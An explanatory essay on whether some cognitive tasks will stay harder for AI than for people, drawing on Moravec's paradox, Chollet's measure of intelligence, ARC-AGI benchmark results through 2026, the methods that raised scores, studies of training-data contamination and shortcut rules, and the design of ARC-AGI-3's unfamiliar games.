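# Will some cognitive tasks stay harder for AI than for people? Evidence from games and abstract reasoning tests

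## What would it mean for a task to stay harder for AI than for people?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems and people differ in which tasks they do well. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which hardly anyone can do in their head. People need no special skill to mark each cat in a photograph, but software did not match them at it until the 2010s. *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) uses these two cases to introduce an old puzzle about machines. A newer case comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, but at first it scored poorly on simple two-dimensional puzzle games that untrained members of the public can finish.

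For several years, the best AI models failed at puzzles and games of this sort. Between late 2024 and December 2026, AI caught up with people on most of them. Whether any will stay harder for AI depends partly on what "harder" means and how general the claim is.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in the 1988 book *Mind Children* that it is fairly easy to make computers perform at adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very difficult to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. The remark drew on experience from the early 1970s, which Moravec described in the 1991 essay *The Universal Robot*. Groups at MIT and Stanford had attached television cameras and robot arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs already performed about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and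 often failed completely.

Moravec explained the pattern by evolution. Animals have had perhaps a billion years to refine seeing and moving, while people have had less than 100,000 years of abstract thought, so the older skills are far better engineered and harder to copy. Erdil adds that a skill's age matters only if being better at it helped animals survive and reproduce. The pattern may seem odd because people tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best performers outdo the typical one. Nearly everyone walks well, so walking looks easy, but the best mathematicians are many times more productive than the average one, so mathematics looks hard. Erdil concluded in December 2024 that AI would probably master the abstract parts of mathematics and science before plumbing or surgery.

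In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox and argues that nobody has tested it. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, each rated for difficulty to people and to machines. Narayanan argues that researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, ignoring those that are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, and mostly avoiding those that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Among the tasks that remain, what is easy for people is bound to look hard for machines, and vice versa. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a task too hard for machines, which improved abruptly around 2012 with methods whose main ideas dated from the 1980s.

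This is a good argument against using the paradox to forecast, but it doesn't show that the individual gaps are unreal. The designers of the newer puzzles deliberately looked for tasks that people do easily and machines do badly, and they found some. Their puzzles also don't fit Moravec's own list well. They need no dexterity and look rather like items from an intelligence test, which Moravec had classed as easy for machines.

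### The models and the tests

Most of the AI systems tested on these puzzles are large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to continue a piece of text. They read and write in tokens, each about as long as a short word or part of a word, and companies charge by the token. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. Since late 2024, the leading ones have been reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while solving a task, rather than during its training. Using more of it often raises the score, so a score means little unless we know how much the model used.

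An agent is a model that repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and receives the result. The model only produces output, so it needs other software, called a harness, to pass it the observations, keep its memory and carry out its moves. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses.

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data, and a high score may then reflect memory more than ability, so designers hold some tasks back. The ARC Prize Foundation, founded by Mike Knoop and the AI researcher François Chollet, runs the ARC-AGI series of tests and uses three kinds of task set. Anyone can see the public tasks. The Foundation uses semi-private tasks only to test models through a company's interface, which carries a small risk of leakage, and reserves fully private tasks for its own competition. ARC-AGI-1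 and ARC-AGI-2 consist of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids, infers the rule and applies it to a new grid. The Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third test as a set of small games without instructions, in which the player has to discover even the goal.

### Four measures that can disagree

A task can be harder for a model because the model fails at it more often. But a model that succeeds just as often may still need more attempts or moves, or cost more to run, or take longer. Imagine twenty puzzle boxes on a screen, each with a different hidden catch. A typical adult and an AI model both try all of them, with these invented results:

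| Measure | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened, out of 20 | 17 | 19 |
| Moves per opened box | 30 | 45 |
| Cost per box | $2 | $9 |
| Minutes per box | 6 | 4 |

The boxes are harder for the person when measured by success rate and time, but harder for the model when measured by moves and money. The rows also affect one another. A smaller token budget would lower the model's cost, but the model might then fail on boxes it used to open. The second row can also mislead, because a player who gives up on the hardest boxes is averaged only over the easier ones and so looks better.

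Real results show the same disagreement. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports two runs of a preview of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, on 100 semi-private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. With six sampled answers per puzzle, o3 got 75.7% right, at 1.3 minutes and about $27 per puzzle. With 1,024 samples, it got 87.5% right, at 13.8 minutes and $4,560 per puzzle. ARC Prize calculated these prices later from the rate for a related model. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average, and paying a person to solve one cost roughly $5. So o3 came close to people in accuracy but cost about five times as much in one run and about 900 times as much in the other.

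The comparison also depends on how human performance is measured. According to Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel*, the average person scored 66% on ARC-AGI-2, but the combined answers of five to ten people would include a correct answer to every question. A model that scored 80% would therefore beat the average person but not the group. Test designers who describe a set of puzzles as fully solvable by people usually mean by a group.

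### Intelligence as efficient learning

The theory behind the ARC-AGI tests gives special weight to how much practice a solver needs. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a given task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, and could have used the same ability to learn many other things. A chess program's skill doesn't show that the program has this ability, because the skill may come from the programmers' intelligence instead.

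Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, relative to three quantities. Priors are what the system knows before it meets the task. Experience is the practice or data it then gets. Generalization difficulty is roughly how much the situations in the final test differ from those in practice. If two systems start with similar priors and get equal practice on tasks not known in advance, the one that ends up more skilled counts as more intelligent.

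The formal version separates a learner from what it produces. During training, the learner encounters a situation, generates a "skill program" to respond to it, receives a score and other feedback, updates itself, and repeats the cycle. An evaluation phase then measures how well the resulting program handles new situations. For a game-playing network, the training procedure is the learner, and the finished, frozen network is the skill program. A benchmark that tests only the finished network can measure its skill but provides very little information about how efficiently that skill was acquired.

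A fair comparison on these terms requires people and AI systems to have similar priors. Chollet therefore built puzzles that rely only on knowledge that developmental psychologists attribute to human infants: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, that small quantities can be compared and added, and that space has a basic geometry. The puzzles use no words or learned symbols. Chollet also warned that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it, and a model trained on a large part of the written record probably has such priors.

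Chollet did not offer this as the "one true" definition, and it favours one of the four measures over the others. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper acknowledges that time, computing power and risk are also resources, but it measures efficiency only by the number of moves a player needs in a game it has never seen before. Internal reasoning does not count as a move, so a model could in principle use a huge number of tokens on each turn and still earn a perfect efficiency score.

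### One test, one ability, or always something

The prediction that AI will stay worse than people at puzzles like these could mean that no model will ever match people on a particular test, such as ARC-AGI-2. It could also mean that AI will stay worse at a particular ability, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game, whichever games the examiner picks. Or it could be the much broader claim that, at every future date, some task will be easy for ordinary people but too hard for the best AI at the time.

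A high enough AI score on ARC-AGI-2 would refute the prediction about that test, but not the broad prediction, which names no task and so allows a different one for each new model. The broad prediction could therefore hold even if no single task stayed harder for every model. When o3 did so well on ARC-AGI-1, the Foundation's early data suggested that it might score under 30% on the forthcoming ARC-AGI-2, while a smart person would still get over 95%. The Foundation has since made new tests part of its method, and calls the gap between AI and human-level general intelligence a moving target that requires them as models improve.

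No finite number of solved tests can disprove the broad prediction, but the experience of test designers is relevant. If AI masters new tests sooner, or if new tests are more demanding for people, then tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI are probably becoming scarcer. There is some sign of both. ARC-AGI-1 stayed difficult for AI from 2019 to 2024, and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people about 300 seconds, ten times as long as one from ARC-AGI-1. The broad prediction could also come true in an uninteresting way, if people kept finding trick questions that each exploit a quirk of one model and stop working after the next round of training. Such questions would be weak evidence of any lasting difference in ability.

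Predictions about an ability are the hardest to settle. Success in hidden games is better evidence than success in public ones, but it is evidence only about games of that kind. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* acknowledges this limit in its own test, whose games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

The Foundation defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its December 2024 post on o3 gives the original wording of Chollet's criterion for AGI, which is that AGI is here once it has become "simply impossible" to devise tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". By this criterion, AGI arrives when the broad prediction fails. One strength of the criterion is that a system cannot meet it by solving any single benchmark. But it is hard to apply, because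 designers who fail to find such a task may have lacked the right idea, and because "hard" could refer to any of the four measures. For example, a system that solved everything people can solve, at $4,560 a puzzle, would meet the criterion if only accuracy counted, but not if cost did.

### Where matters stood in December 2026

By then, accuracy on the three ARC-AGI tests no longer separated the best models from people. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the first, second and third tests. The last figure depends on the harness, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives 70.3% for the same model in the Foundation's minimal one. When GPT-6 Astra passed the human baseline for moves in September, the Foundation had said it was not claiming that the model was AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require coming up with new ideas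 instead of applying known ones.

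## How did models come to solve the ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles?

The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the puzzles. By November 2026 the best model solved nearly all of them, and almost as many of the harder ones in ARC-AGI-2. Most of that rise came from four methods: program search, test-time training, long chains of reasoning and refinement loops. Their differences are easiest to see when all four are tried on the same puzzle.

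### A small puzzle, worked through

An ARC-AGI puzzle has at least two example pairs, typically three, and one or more test grids. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. People see the colours, but language models usually receive them as digits from 0 to 9. The table shows a made-up puzzle, much smaller than most real ones. Each column is one grid of three rows, and 0 is the empty background.

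| Pair 1, before | Pair 1, after | Pair 2, before | Pair 2, after | Test grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 4 | 0 0 4 | 0 7 0 | 0 7 0 | 2 0 0 |
| 0 2 4 | 0 0 4 | 0 7 3 | 0 7 0 | 2 0 6 |
| 1 2 4 | 0 0 4 | 5 7 3 | 0 7 0 | 2 8 6 |

In the first pair, only the right-hand column stays. The rule might be to keep the right-hand column, to keep colour 4, or to keep the tallest bar. In the second pair, the bar that stays is in the middle and has colour 7, which eliminates the first two possibilities. Keeping the tallest bar in the test grid leaves only a column of 2s on the left. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid, and an answer counts only if every cell is correct.

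Guessing is hopeless because even a grid of nine cells can be filled in a billion ways. Remembering past puzzles doesn't help much either, because the designers gave each puzzle its own rule. Neural networks usually learn a pattern from thousands of examples, but each puzzle provides only two or three pairs. Many rules fit so few pairs, so the solver has to prefer simple ones about objects, sizes and positions. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, this combination of unique tasks and few examples kept ARC-AGI-1 difficult for AI from 2019 to 2024.

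### How well people do

LeGris, Vong and colleagues (*H-ARC*, 2024) gave the 800 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles to 1,729 online workers. Most workers got five random puzzles and three attempts at each. On average, they solved 76.2% of the training puzzles and 64.2% of the evaluation puzzles, which are harder. With two attempts, the number models get, they solved 60.2% of the evaluation puzzles. A third of the people given evaluation puzzles solved every one they tried, and a sixth solved none. Only about ten people tried each puzzle, yet 790 of the 800 were solved by at least one person.

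These workers earned a flat $10, plus a possible $1 bonus, and about a quarter of those in the evaluation group quit early. People with more reason to try may do much better. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that two people who tested the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, and that between them they solved every puzzle.

The ARC Prize Foundation ran its own test of people on ARC-AGI-2, described by Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) in *ARC-AGI-2*. The 407 participants, all members of the public, worked alone at computers in a conference room and earned $115 to $150 a session, plus $5 for each puzzle solved. They succeeded in 62% of their attempts, including attempts at puzzles that the designers later dropped. For the puzzles that were kept, the success rate was 66% averaged over attempts and 75% averaged over puzzles. The post *ARC-AGI-2 human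 baseline surpassed (updated)* objects that the 75% figure mostly reflects the large public training set, where the Foundation put the easy puzzles. Epoch AI's *ARC-AGI-2* puts the average person at 60%, which is probably closer to the truth for the puzzles on which models are scored. People did far better as a group, since each evaluation puzzle was solved by at least two of them within two attempts. Success had no clear relation to a person's occupation, mathematical background or programming experience.

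People's solving times are less certain than their success rates. The Foundation usually gives about 30 seconds per puzzle for ARC-AGI-1 and 300 for ARC-AGI-2, but its own 2025 paper gives an average of 2.7 minutes for ARC-AGI-2. The workers in the study by LeGris and colleagues took over four minutes per attempt on the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles and over six on the evaluation puzzles. They probably spent much of that time drawing the answer and describing the rule in words. When the researchers counted only pauses of five seconds or more, as a rough measure of thinking time, they got 66 seconds for the training puzzles and 97 for the evaluation puzzles. So 30 seconds looks low for the average person, and the real difference between the two tests may be less than tenfold.

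### The scores from 2020 to 2026

The table combines results from ARC Prize, its competition reports and Faisal. Competition winners' main scores come from private puzzles and most other scores from semi-private puzzles, so small differences between rows mean little. The Foundation tested the 2020 and 2024 winners on ARC-AGI-2 only after its release in March 2025.

| Date | System | Main method | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
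|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | Program search | about 20% | 1.6% |
| 2024 | Models without reasoning | Direct prediction | 4.5–14% | 0% |
| Late 2024 | The ARChitects, competition winner | Test-time training | 53.5% | 2.5% |
| December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, preview | Long reasoning | 75.7–87.5% | — |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3, as released, medium setting | Long reasoning | 53% | 3% |
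| November 2025 | NVARC, competition winner | Test-time training | — | 24.03% |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's software | Refinement loop | — | 54% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Long reasoning | 98.5% | 89.2% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Long reasoning | 98.5% | 95.8% |
| December 2026 | Yi-Chia Chen, competition winner | Offline system | — | 91.25% |

### Program search

The 2020 winner used program search. A programmer writes a library of small operations on grids, such as "find the separate objects", "pick the largest" or "mirror the grid". The software tries a huge number of combinations of these operations on the "before" grids. It discards any combination that fails to produce the "after" grids, and applies one that remains to the test grid. In the bar puzzle, "find the objects, pick the largest, erase the rest" would work.

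With a library of 100 operations, the number of possible programs grows from 10,000 at two steps to 100 million at four. The search also can't find a rule that needs an operation missing from the library. Even so, brute force went further than the test's designer had intended. The 2020 teams together solved 49% of the private puzzles, mostly with variants of this method, according to Chollet and colleagues, who concluded that nearly half of the test might reward computing power more than abstract reasoning. When the Foundation built ARC-AGI-2, it removed every puzzle that the 2020 entries had solved, which helps explain why the old winner scored only 1.6% on the new test.

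Program search has improved since then. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger present a program that uses no neural network and looks for the rule that describes the examples most compactly. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor. When they combined it with the neural system that had won in 2025, the two scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard.

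### Test-time training

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold, but the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose only to about 34%. Language models on their own did worse, and ARC Prize (2024) lists OpenAI's GPT-4o at 5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 14%. These models had to produce the answer grid straight away and could not try out an idea and reject it. Their weights, the numbers a network learns in training, also stayed the same from one puzzle to the next.

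Test-time training changes the model's weights for each puzzle. It usually starts with a model already trained on puzzles in this format. The software turns the new puzzle's examples into a small training set, for instance by hiding one "after" grid and having the model predict it from the other pairs. It also rotates, mirrors and recolours the grids to make many versions of each exercise. Brief training on these versions moves the weights towards the rule they share, and the adjusted model then predicts the answer to the test grid. In the bar puzzle, recolouring changes the digits but leaves the tallest bar the tallest, so training on recoloured versions steers the model away from rules about particular digits.

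A team called the ARChitects won the 2024 competition this way with 53.5%. Another team, MindsAI, scored 55.5% but didn't publish its code, so it could not win. Other strong entries had a model write a program for each puzzle instead of predicting the grid directly. ARC Prize reported that these two approaches tend to solve different puzzles, so some teams combined them.

An entry using test-time training also won in 2025, on ARC-AGI-2. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes this entry, from NVIDIA's NVARC team, as a fairly small model of 4 billion parameters trained on large numbers of computer-generated puzzles. It scored 24.03%, about ten times what the previous year's winner scored on the same test, but less than half of what an average person scores.

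### Long chains of reasoning

Reasoning models keep their weights fixed and do the extra computation by generating text. Given the bar puzzle, such a model might write that the right-hand column stays, then find that the second pair contradicts this. It might then try the tallest bar instead, check that rule against both pairs, and fill in the answer row by row. In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues interpret this chain of reasoning as a program that the model writes in ordinary language for a single puzzle.

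Longer chains let a model make more guesses and checks, though a long chain isn't always necessary. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, which is built to reason for longer, used 138,000. A system can also write many chains for the same puzzle and choose among their answers. The preview of o3 did this in December 2024, and writing 1,024 chains per puzzle instead of 6 raised its score by about 12 percentage points.

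OpenAI's o3 was the first system to pass the nominal human baseline, only a few months after the company's first reasoning model, o1-preview, scored 18%. That result came from a preview version of o3 that used far more computation than most users would pay for. The version OpenAI later released scored 53% at its medium setting, about the same as the much smaller winner of the 2024 competition.

Reasoning models' scores then fell almost back to zero on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues listed no reasoning model scoring above 3%, and they treated anything under 5% as noise. Many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles had a single rule, such as "objects fall down", while the new ones combine several. In one, the solver has to crop the picture to a framed area, resize the coloured shapes inside it, and fit each shape into a hole of the same outline. In another, the solver places objects one after another,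 and each position depends on where the last object went, so an early mistake makes the later placements wrong too. Other puzzles define symbols within the grid, or apply a rule differently depending on what surrounds an object.

### Refinement loops

A reasoning model checks its guesses by writing about them, and it can misread a grid or lose count. Software can do the same check exactly because the examples come with their answers. A refinement loop produces a candidate solution, tests it this way, feeds the result back, and repeats.

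The company Poetiq built a well-known loop of this kind. According to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, the software has a language model write code to solve the puzzle, runs the code, checks the output and has the model fix errors. It then combines the results of several independent runs. ARC Prize (2025) verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, at a much higher price per puzzle. The best model without such a loop at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6%. The researcher Jeremy Berman built a loop that improves rules written in plain English, and Eric Pang built one that writes Python and saves useful pieces of code for later puzzles.

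A wrong program can pass the check if the examples also fit its rule. Suppose that the model's first program for the bar puzzle keeps the highest digit. The program reproduces both "after" grids, because the tallest bar has the highest digit in each pair, so the loop accepts it. In the test grid, though, the highest digit is the lone 8 in the bottom row, so the program gives the wrong answer. Several independent runs offer some protection, since another run may find a different rule and give a different answer.

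In December 2025, the Foundation expected AI companies to build loops like these into their own models. The companies have published little about how far they did so, but their models soon overtook Poetiq's result. ARC Prize lists GPT-5.6 at 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 in July 2026 and GPT-6 at 95.0% in September. By then ARC-AGI-1 was saturated, meaning that the best systems scored too high for the test to separate them. Ten entries from three companies have exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in the Foundation's table. Weaker models still differ widely on ARC-AGI-2. In October, Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 57.5% and a model in NVIDIA's Nemotron series scored 1.9%.

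### Did the models practise on lookalike puzzles?

The most serious doubt about these scores is that the models may have been trained on the puzzles or close copies of them, as the Foundation itself suspects. Companies do not publish their training data, and they had good reason to want high scores on a famous test.

The ARC Prize Foundation's best-known evidence that a model had trained on ARC data is a line in the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." These match the usual ARC-AGI colour scheme, in which 3 is green and 6 is magenta. But the Foundation's prompt contained only digits and didn't mention the colours or the name of the test, so the model must have learned the colour code during training. The Foundation concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model, "either incidentally or intentionally", but was unsure how much this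 had helped.

By itself, the colour code proves only that the model had been exposed to the puzzle format. This is unsurprising, since hundreds of puzzles have been public since 2019 and the Foundation publishes training puzzles for developers. A model could have learned the colour code and still have to work out each hidden rule.

A second possibility is more troubling because it gets around the protection that unique puzzles were supposed to give. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve new ARC-style puzzles, check the answers with a program, and train the model on the chains of reasoning that led to correct answers. The improved model can then repeat the process, eventually producing millions of practice puzzles. These may cover the possible rules so densely that any hidden puzzle closely resembles one of them. The model would never have seen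 the bar puzzle, but it might have practised keeping the shortest bar, the widest bar and the most common colour.

ARC-AGI-2 may have been especially open to gains from practice on similar puzzles. Its designers matched the public and hidden sets closely in difficulty so that a score on one would predict a score on the other. This is good test design, but if the puzzles are also alike in kind, practice on the public ones becomes more useful. Training on synthetic puzzles certainly works to some extent, since NVARC won the 2025 competition with their help, as it openly disclosed.

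How much a model's practice matters depends on what the score is meant to measure. A model that has practised on a million similar puzzles can solve new ones, so a prediction that AI would never solve them is wrong. But Chollet's theory defines intelligence as skill gained relative to practice, and by that definition a person who solves the puzzles after one tutorial has shown more intelligence than a model that practised on a million.

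Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested for overfamiliarity by replacing each digit with a symbol, so that 0 became an exclamation mark, 1 a question mark and so on. The logic of every puzzle stayed the same. On the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77.2% to 63.2% in one run and from 80.8% to 67.1% in another. On ARC-AGI-2 it fell from about 23% to 17% and 13%.

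The researchers think the model had overfitted to the digits and may also have used their numerical values as clues. But rows of punctuation may also be harder for a language model to read, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. The test was also preliminary and covered only one model at a medium setting. Still, the model kept over four-fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score in a format it had probably never practised, so familiarity with the digits helped but can't account for most of the result.

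### The intended rule or a shortcut

The main study of whether models get the right answers for the right reasons is by Beger and colleagues, including the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles in the same format, built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had to give both an answer grid and the rule behind it. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the designers' intended idea, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples at all.

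In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude gave that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude used a complicated rule about how often each value occurred and got the right answer by luck.

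When o3 received the grids as text and could use programming tools, it solved 75.6% of the puzzles, slightly more than the 73% people solved in an earlier study. But about 27% of its correct answers came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% of people's. The human figure is probably a little low, because 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. Excluding those raises it to about 9%. The models' rules referred more often to cells, rows and values, while people's referred more often to shapes and objects.

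Part of this difference may come from the format. The people saw coloured pictures, in which no colour is "higher" than another, while the models saw digits, which have an order. The study did not test people on the digits. Mitchell's group accepts this point, but replies that it is questioning whether high scores show humanlike abstraction, and that the models got those scores when given digits.

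When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, its accuracy fell to 29.2%, but it stated the intended rule for 40% of them. It often found the rule but failed to draw the result. Accuracy therefore overstated the models' grasp of the concepts when the puzzles were given as text and understated it when they were given as pictures.

In the study, o3 was wrong much more often when it used a shortcut. In the text condition, it gave the intended rule for about 275 puzzles and got 11 of them wrong. It gave an unintended rule that fitted the examples for about 137 and got 61 of those wrong. Such shortcuts fail nearly half the time because the test grid often differs from the examples in the feature that the shortcut relies on. A model that scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 can't be using many shortcuts that fail so often, unless its second attempt regularly corrects the first. This argument is indirect, because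 ConceptARC is a different test and the study covered no model released after 2025. But it does suggest that the 27% figure for o3 should not be applied to the models of 2026.

### What hidden puzzles and offline runs rule out

Keeping test puzzles hidden from developers is the usual way to guard against models memorising the answers in training. The semi-private puzzles still pass through the AI companies' own interfaces, so they are much less protected than the private ones. For the private puzzles, competitors submit their whole system, which runs on limited hardware without internet access, so the puzzles never reach an AI company.

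Entrants can learn about private puzzles from their scores, because each score is a small hint about which changes help on those particular puzzles. The Foundation used the same 100 private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in four competitions, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that it released about 10,000 scores on them. ARC-AGI-2 reduces this risk by using semi-private puzzles for the running leaderboard and a separate private set for the final ranking.

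This makes the 2026 competition good evidence that high scores do not depend on leaked answers. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) confirms that Yi-Chia Chen's winning score came from the hidden part of the test. Faisal reports that three other teams passed 85%, and that all the winning systems are open source, so other researchers can study how they work. A year earlier, the winning score was 24.03%.

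*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an offline system built on an open-source language model of 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on four small graphics processors. Several copies of the model write and test programs for a puzzle in separate workspaces, and a "refiner" then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard within the twelve-hour limit. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary choices in design and training, with no single decisive trick.

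However, running a system offline does not show whether its model was trained on similar puzzles. Frieder's system starts from another developer's language model, which may have been trained on millions of ARC-style puzzles before the competition began. Keeping the test hidden prevents developers from learning its answers, but they can still train a model on puzzles that resemble it.

Systems that start with almost no training better show what is possible without such practice. One of them, CompressARC, has only 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle on a single consumer graphics card. The 2020 winner had the same score, but on a different set of puzzles and with a hand-written library of operations. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1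 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half on the public puzzles, including the examples from the evaluation puzzles but not their test answers.

On ARC-AGI-2, CompressARC scored only 4% and Vakde's network 7%. Faisal reports that a 76-million-parameter model, also trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard in 2026. These systems can't have benefited from hidden practice in a large language model's training, and they solve a substantial share of the puzzles. But they remain far below 91.25%, and it is unclear how much of the difference comes from general knowledge and how much from practice on similar puzzles.

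Testing models on more hidden puzzles of the same kind would not distinguish between those two explanations. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper therefore recommends making the private tasks different from any public ones, so that practice on the public tasks helps less.

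## How does ARC-AGI-3 compare a model with people in an unfamiliar game?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games without stated rules or goals. The player has to find evidence of how each game works by acting, whereas an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows all the evidence at the start. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how many moves it needs, compared with people who were also new to the game.

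### What the player sees and can do

Each game, which the Foundation calls an "environment", takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo and a click on any cell. Many games use only some of these. After each action the grid changes, sometimes through a short animation, and then stays still until the player acts again, so quick reflexes give no advantage. The same action in the same situation always has the same result. A player who gets stuck can restart the level. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026) note in *Tycho* that a restart counts as one move for a model.

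The instructions include almost no information about the game. The Foundation's prompt for models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and the rest only explains how to submit a move. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, human testers received the same prompt and list of available actions. The Foundation told neither group that this was an ARC test.

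Every game has at least six levels, and *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels across the 25 public games. The first level is an easy tutorial. Later levels introduce new rules and combine them with earlier ones. In the game bp35, for example, the character moves upwards when gravity points up, and clicking on a green support removes it. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) identifies 320 rules that a player needs to finish the public games, or about 13 per game.

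Players cannot see some of the information that matters. Lehmann and colleagues describe a level of the game tu93 that allows 50 moves but shows the remaining moves only as a bar of 64 cells. The bar loses one cell after the first move and two more after the second. From this, even a player who counts every cell can only work out that the limit is between 43 and 51 moves.

### Exploring, modelling, setting goals and planning

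The Foundation designed the games to test four abilities, and Liu and colleagues recorded people using all four abilities. The researchers paid online participants to think aloud while playing the public games, and analysed 144 plays by 64 people who reached the end of a game.

Exploration means acting to get information. One player of lf52 did not know what some new purple objects were, so they clicked on them, then tried jumping a green object across them. Modelling means learning the rules well enough to predict what an action will do. One bp35 player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tested the idea and rejected it.

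Goal-setting means deciding what would count as winning. In tu93, a player guessed that a green endpoint was the goal and headed for it before knowing whether the guess was right. Planning and execution mean finding a series of moves that leads to the goal, and changing the plan when it fails. In lp85, a player planned to place an orange object first and a yellow one second, but moving the yellow object also moved the orange one, so the player had to rethink the plan.

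People often used several of these abilities at once. Liu and colleagues classified 47% of people's moves as pursuing a goal, 9% as gathering information and 28% as doing both. On average, people first showed they understood a rule about 91 moves after it first took effect. A language model assigned most of these labels, and the researchers found few errors when they checked samples by hand.

The test's score counts exploratory moves the same way as moves towards the goal. It therefore measures learning as well as skill, since a player can't practise before the count begins. But it also combines the four abilities into one number, so a model that understands the rules but plans badly can score the same as one that discovers the rules slowly and plans well.

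### How the designers tried to keep the games unfamiliar

The games are meant to require only the same kind of basic knowledge as ARC-AGI-1, plus some intuitive physics, such as knowing that things fall and bounce. The designers left out letters, numerals, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and conventions such as green meaning "go". Each game has a four-character code because an ordinary name might hint at what to do.

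The designers also wanted every game to differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. To check for overlap within the set, they use computer programs that solve the games. Two games are probably too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than their two separate programs combined. For example, if each game needs its own 400-line program, a shared program of 400 lines or fewer would meet that threshold.

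This check can't show that a game is unlike everything a player already knows. In about a quarter of the human plays that Liu and colleagues analysed, the person compared something in the game to something outside it. Models did so almost as often. One compared lf52 to peg solitaire, and another used Lights Out, an electronic puzzle, to interpret ft09. The combination of rules is new to the player, but some of its parts are familiar.

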